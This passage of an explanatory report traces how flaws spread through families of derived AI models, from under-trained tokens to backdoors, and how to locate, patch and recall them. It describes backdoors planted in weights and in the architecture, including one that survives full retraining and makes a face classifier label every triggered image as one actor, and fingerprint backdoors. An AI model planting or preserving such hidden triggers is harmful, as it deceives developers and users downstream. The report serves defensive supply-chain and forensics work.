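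Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this stability to mark a model's origin in *UTF*. They trained a Llama 2 model to answer one sequence of under-trained tokens with another, then fine-tuned it separately on four datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples. After each fine-tuning, the model still gave the answer it had been trained to give. They tested a response they had planted rather than the original fault, but the result confirms that ordinary fine-tuning can leave what a model has learned about these tokens almost unchanged.

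### Backdoors in the architecture

An architecture includes operations with no trainable weights, such as adding two sets of numbers or taking the larger of two values. An *architectural backdoor* uses operations like these to carry a signal from the trigger to the model's output. Training can change the weights around this route but does not remove it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether backdoors in a small image classifier survive retraining. The researchers planted one kind of backdoor in the architecture and two kinds in the weights, each with a success rate above 90%. They then reset every weight to a new starting value and trained the models to recognise faces instead. The two backdoors in the weights disappeared completely, but the architectural backdoor's trigger still cut accuracy to the level of random guessing, and the model labelled every image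 as the actor Will Smith.

The retrained classifier had none of the original weights, so a family tree based on weights would treat it as the start of a new lineage. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that such backdoors often survive full retraining. In the face-recognition test, the backdoor slightly reduced accuracy on normal images, which might reveal it. It is unclear how common such backdoors are in practice. None of the 289 flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' closer analysis was flagged for a backdoor.

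### How replacing a file can end the inheritance

Exact copying preserves a flaw in a file, but it also preserves a repair. Converting a pickle file to SafeTensors puts the same weights into a new file and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A model that uses only the new file no longer has the pickle risk, and neither do models that people later make from it, unless someone goes back to the old format. By contrast, a developer who tries to remove a backdoor from the weights seldom knows which weights to change, and further training may only weaken it. (Getting a new file to models that already exist is a separate problem.)

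A developer can also replace code without retraining the model if the new code performs the same calculations. With an architectural backdoor, the developer has to find and remove the extra route, and the weights may need some retraining if they have adapted to it.

Tokenizers are harder to replace. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried deleting the rules that create faulty tokens, so that the tokenizer would split the same text into smaller pieces. They defined faulty tokens broadly, as those the model could not correctly repeat, spell or give the length of. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the deletions fixed 37% of the faulty tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, so the share of faulty tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. The rules depend on one another, so in a Qwen model, deleting the rule that creates "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure".

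Tang and colleagues developed a better repair that changes neither the tokenizer nor the weights. They built a table that replaces each faulty token with normal tokens that spell the same text, just before the text enters the model. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average and broke no normal ones. The best replacements differed between models, so a derived model might need its own table.

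The closest biological comparison is with *mitochondria*, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They have their own DNA, which a child normally inherits only from its mother. A merged model likewise usually takes its tokenizer from one parent, so a flaw in the tokenizer isn't diluted as it would be in averaged weights. Doctors can prevent some mitochondrial diseases by moving the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. This can carry over a few faulty mitochondria, which may multiply later, whereas replacing a flawed file leaves nothing of the old one behind.

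## Tracing where a flaw entered and repairing models already derived

A flaw in a model's weights is harder to deal with than a flawed file, which a developer can simply replace once they know which one it is. Someone first has to work out where the flaw entered the lineage, because that determines which other models may have it.

An investigator can estimate where a flaw entered a lineage by checking which models share it, much as biologists date a mutation by checking which tissues share it. The flaw most likely entered at the most recent common ancestor of the affected models. If it entered earlier, every unaffected branch from that point must have lost it. The inference is reliable only if flaws seldom disappear and seldom pass from one branch to another.

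### Comparing two possible sources

Suppose that in the invented family of A and its children B, C and D, 48 of B's 60 children have a flaw, but C, C's five children and D do not. Nobody can test A directly because its developer has withdrawn it.

To decide between A and B, an investigator can compare how probable these results are under each explanation. If the flaw entered at B, then C, its children and D are certain to be clean. If it entered at A, B must have inherited it while C and D both lost it. With a transmission rate of 0.8, the probability of that is

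0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032

The results are therefore about 31 times as probable if the flaw entered at B. B's children don't affect this ratio, because their chance of inheriting the flaw from B is the same however B got it.

C's children add no evidence either, since a clean C has no flaw to pass on. But if C were unavailable, its five clean children would be almost as informative as C itself. The probability that either C lost the flaw, or C kept it and all five children lost it, is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2⁵, or 0.2003. The ratio would still be about 31 to 1.

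| Transmission rate | Probability of the results if the flaw entered at A, relative to B | Ratio in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.148 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.032 | 31 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 10,000 to 1 |

The evidence that the flaw entered at B is weakest when the transmission rate is one third. At lower rates, if the flaw entered at A, C and D could easily have failed to inherit it, but B would be unlikely to have inherited it. With perfect copying, as in cell division, a single child without the flaw would rule out A as the source.

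These ratios measure only the strength of the test results. An investigator might suspect A for other reasons, for example because its developer trained it on far more unscreened text. If A seemed ten times as likely as B before the tests, the final odds would be only about 3 to 1 in favour of B.

Imperfect tests weaken the evidence too. If a test detects the flaw in only half of the models that have it, the ratio falls from 31:1 to about 9:1, because C, D and C's children may have the flaw and still pass. The 9:1 ratio assumes that the test misses the flaw in each model independently. If one cause, such as a chat format that the test doesn't use, hides the flaw in every model outside B's branch, the clean results are hardly evidence.

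### Crossed branches and wrong labels

Suppose one of C's children acquires the flaw by being trained on B's answers or merged with one of B's children. The latest common ancestor of the affected models is then A, so the investigator would place the flaw's origin a generation too early. Testing C can expose the mistake, because if C lacks the flaw, its child can't have inherited it from C.

The opposite error is also possible. If 48 developers who built on B used the same poisoned dataset, the flaw entered 48 times, and B itself may be clean. If a student model from an unrelated base learned the flaw from B's answers, its flaw would look like a separate event because it shares no ancestor with the other affected models.

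All of this assumes the family tree is correct, but the parents listed on Hugging Face are the uploaders' own claims. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, checked 101 of these claims by comparing the models' weights. Two of the models appeared unrelated to their declared parents. Several others were related to the declared parent but much closer to a different model. Eight of these named the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights differed from it by about 9.5% and from the base version by only 0.09%.

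Ritch doesn't conclude that these labels are wrong, but such an error could bias estimates of the transmission rate. If a flaw entered during Qwen's post-training, models made from the base version would never have had it. An investigator who trusted the labels would count eight such models as having lost the flaw, which would make the estimate too low.

### Recovering ancestry from weights

Ritch's method, Spanner, describes each layer of a model by how it relates the tokens that the compared models share, so it can compare models with different sizes and tokenizers. The distance ranges from 0 for identical models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuned models were typically 0.14 from their parents, and a model quantized to 4 bits was 0.26 from the original.

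Spanner detected 82 of 83 documented parent-child pairs at a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs. It missed a small Llama model that Meta made by cutting down a larger one and then training the smaller model at length by distillation. PhyloLM, an older method that compares models' outputs, detected 55 of the 83.

Finding individual links is easier than getting a whole tree right. When Ritch built a tree from the distances, only 35 of 49 known families came out intact, or 40 with a second tree-building method. An investigator needs the correct branching order to work out when a flaw entered, so these figures are more relevant than the higher ones for individual links. Spanner also can't identify which of two models is the parent, and Ritch didn't test it against someone trying to hide a model's origin.

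Spanner can't detect distillation, so Ritch recommends combining it with a method based on outputs. His results give limited support for this. In seven examples, PhyloLM, one such method, placed the distilled students no closer to their teachers than the students' base models were. It also made independently trained models from the same company look related.

The weights contain some information about time. In a Pythia training run, the square of Spanner's distance between a checkpoint and the finished model was almost proportional to the sum of the learning rates over the remaining training steps. Biologists similarly use accumulated mutations to estimate how long ago two species separated. For models, the distance could show roughly how much training separates a parent from its child, but not when during that training a flaw appeared.

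### Recovering ancestry from behaviour

Investigators often can't get a model's weights, especially when a company offers the model only as an online service. *LLM DNA* describes a method that needs only the model's written answers. Each model answers 600 questions from six public datasets, another model converts the answers to numbers, and a random projection, the same one for every model, compresses those numbers into a short signature. Models that behave alike have similar signatures.

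The study computed signatures for 305 models and trained a classifier to separate 83 documented related pairs from 83 random ones. On pairs held back from training, the classifier was right about 92–93% of the time, compared with 74% for PhyloLM and 59% for guessing that models from the same organisation are related. But random pairs are easy to tell from related ones, and the test doesn't show that the method could tell a parent from a sibling, which an investigator would need to do.

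The signatures can still suggest where to look. The makers of Vicuna and Orca 2 said they started from Llama but didn't specify which version. Vicuna's signature fell among Llama's base models and Orca 2's among its chat models. But similar behaviour can come from distillation as well as shared weights, so a signature alone doesn't prove descent.

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to recover the direction of descent as well. Their method requires the probabilities a model assigns to given text, which some online services provide. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to the examples used, and later descendants tend to keep part of that increase. For each task, the researchers measure how the average log probability changes from a candidate parent to the model in question.

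| Candidate | Expected change from the candidate to the model |
|---|---|
| Its parent | Up on one task, little change on the rest |
| An earlier ancestor | Up on two or more tasks |
| Its descendant | Down on at least one task |
| A model on another branch | Up on some tasks, down on others |

A candidate's score is the largest increase minus the greater of the second-largest increase and the largest decrease. A true parent should score highest, because only one task has changed. The program then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

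Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees they had made, each with seven or nine models. With the original training examples, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time, and a variant that compares sets of tasks reached 84%. With other examples of the same tasks, the figures fell to 56% and 50%. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the smaller trees. The lower figures are a better guide for tracing flaws, since an investigator seldom has another developer's training data.

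Even those results depend on favourable conditions. The researchers knew the founding model and every task used in the family, no model was missing, and none had been merged. When they used the weights instead of probabilities, they recovered every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. Probabilities are therefore mainly useful when the weights are unavailable.

Lineage attestation addresses a narrower problem, which is to check one claimed parent. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, build an extra model from three sets of weights:

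extra model = parent's initial weights + parent − child

The extra model represents what fine-tuning changed. If the claim is true, the extra model's responses to test inputs, combined with the child's, should match the parent's once all three sets of responses are converted into the same numerical form. Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models.

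The method is also meant to reject a claim that a model's grandparent is its parent, which matters for tracing because the flaw may have entered at the actual parent. But it requires the weights of both the model and its parent, the parent's weights from before its own training, and a trusted authority to examine them. This makes it better suited to a legal dispute than to a search through thousands of models.

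### Why correcting the base is not enough

Finding where a flaw entered doesn't repair the models already derived from the flawed one. A fine-tuned model has its own copy of the weights, so correcting the base model changes only that model and any made from it later.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprint Vector*, describe the same problem with *fingerprints*, harmless backdoors that owners plant to prove a model is theirs. If an owner adds a fingerprint to a base model after others have built on it, the existing derived models don't receive it, so the owner would have to fingerprint each one separately. Xu and colleagues call this "late-stage fingerprinting".

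Someone has to rebuild, patch or withdraw each derived model separately. Adapters are a partial exception, since a user can load one on a corrected base, although it may work less well if the base's weights have changed much.

Rebuilding a model means repeating its fine-tuning from a corrected parent, so the parent has to be corrected first. The table shows how much work this takes in the invented family, including work on the model where the flaw enters.

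| Where the flaw enters | Models to check | Expected repairs if the transmission rate is 0.8 | Generations to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 45 | 3 |
| B | 61 | 49 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A flaw in A requires more checking. It may also take longer to repair, because B's developer has to wait for a corrected A, and the developers of B's children have to wait for a corrected B. A flaw in B requires slightly more repairs on average. In practice, some developers will have lost their data or moved on to other projects, and nobody else can repeat their training exactly.

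If a distilled student has a different base from its teacher, correcting that base won't remove a flaw the student learned from the teacher's answers. Its developer needs new answers from a teacher without the flaw, at least for the kinds of prompts that passed it on.

### One patch for many models

Developers can patch a derived model without repeating its training. Xu and colleagues fingerprinted a copy of a base model, subtracted the original weights and added the difference to models that others had already derived from that base. In eight models derived from Llama 2, one type of fingerprint then worked for 62.5% to 100% of its triggers, depending on the model, and another worked for all of them. In five other model families, both types worked every time.

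The same arithmetic could in principle distribute a repair:

patched child = flawed child + (corrected base − flawed base)

Developers of all the derived models could apply such a patch at once, without waiting for the models above theirs to be repaired. But if a derived model's fine-tuning had already removed the flaw, the patch would subtract it a second time, with unpredictable effects. Xu and colleagues tested adding a behaviour, not removing one, so their success rates may not apply to repairs.

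Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a single patch for a different problem, the loss of safeguards during fine-tuning. They measured how a base model's internal activity differs between prompts it should refuse and prompts it should answer. They built a small adapter from this difference, without any training, and attached it to public models from the same family. They then scored each model on general ability and on how well it resisted harmful requests, resisted requests for help with cyberattacks, and answered harmless requests.

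Eight Llama models averaged 4.2 points below the family's instruction-following model across the four scores, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points. On harmful requests, the patch raised scores by an average of 8.5 points, more than the average loss of 4.9. One of the eight was the original pretrained model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Excluding that model, the average loss on harmful requests would be 3.1 points. The patch did little for general ability, where the eight models had lost the most.

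In the Qwen models, the patch recovered about 36% of the overall loss, but the gains in safety came with larger losses in general ability and in answering harmless requests. Before patching, one Llama model was 14 points less safe than the reference model, while another was 6 points safer. A single patch can therefore help with a weakness that arises separately in many models derived from the same base, but some of those models need it much more than others.

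This patch strengthens refusals in general and is not designed to remove a backdoor. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of risks in AI-written software, describes backdoors in other people's models as even harder to remove than to find. It recommends that any removal method provide verifiable evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### Notice and recall

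Once a repair exists, the people who use affected models have to hear about it. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes two features that can help. Anyone can use the parent tags to list a model's declared descendants, and a developer can name a newer version of a model, which the site then links to from the old model's page. But the documentation mentions no message to the owners of derived models, so they would learn of a correction only if they revisited the parent's page or someone contacted them.

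Security warnings have the same limitation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a warning stays on the flagged model's page while the model's descendants and the software that uses it spread elsewhere. They traced flagged models to code projects that had published 185 software packages, most of them container images, which bundle a program with the other software it needs to run. Anyone who runs an old image may keep using a flawed model after its developer has corrected the original. None of the recurring patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found in developers' code included a check of where a model came from.

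Companies can publish a *bill of materials* for ordinary software, which lists a program's components. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) explains that such lists help users trace a newly discovered weakness forward to the affected products, or a fault back to its source. AI developers have proposed similar lists, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) finds that these lists and model cards describe individual models or datasets without connecting them into a lineage. It proposes that developers exchange signed statements about what each model was made from, which would not have to reveal trade secrets. Companies may have little reason to take part, so regulation or contracts will probably have to require some disclosures, according to the paper.

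Methods for recovering a model's ancestry could fill some of the gaps, but someone has to run them where people share models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects the main barrier to wider use of model forensics to be building it into distribution platforms, rather than the techniques themselves.

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these providers, including through fines, since August 2026. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

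These duties mostly apply only to the original provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Providers must also keep their documentation up to date for companies that build the model into their products, but many open-source models are exempt. The Commission could therefore have a flawed base model withdrawn while models derived from it remained available. A recall also can't delete copies people have already downloaded.
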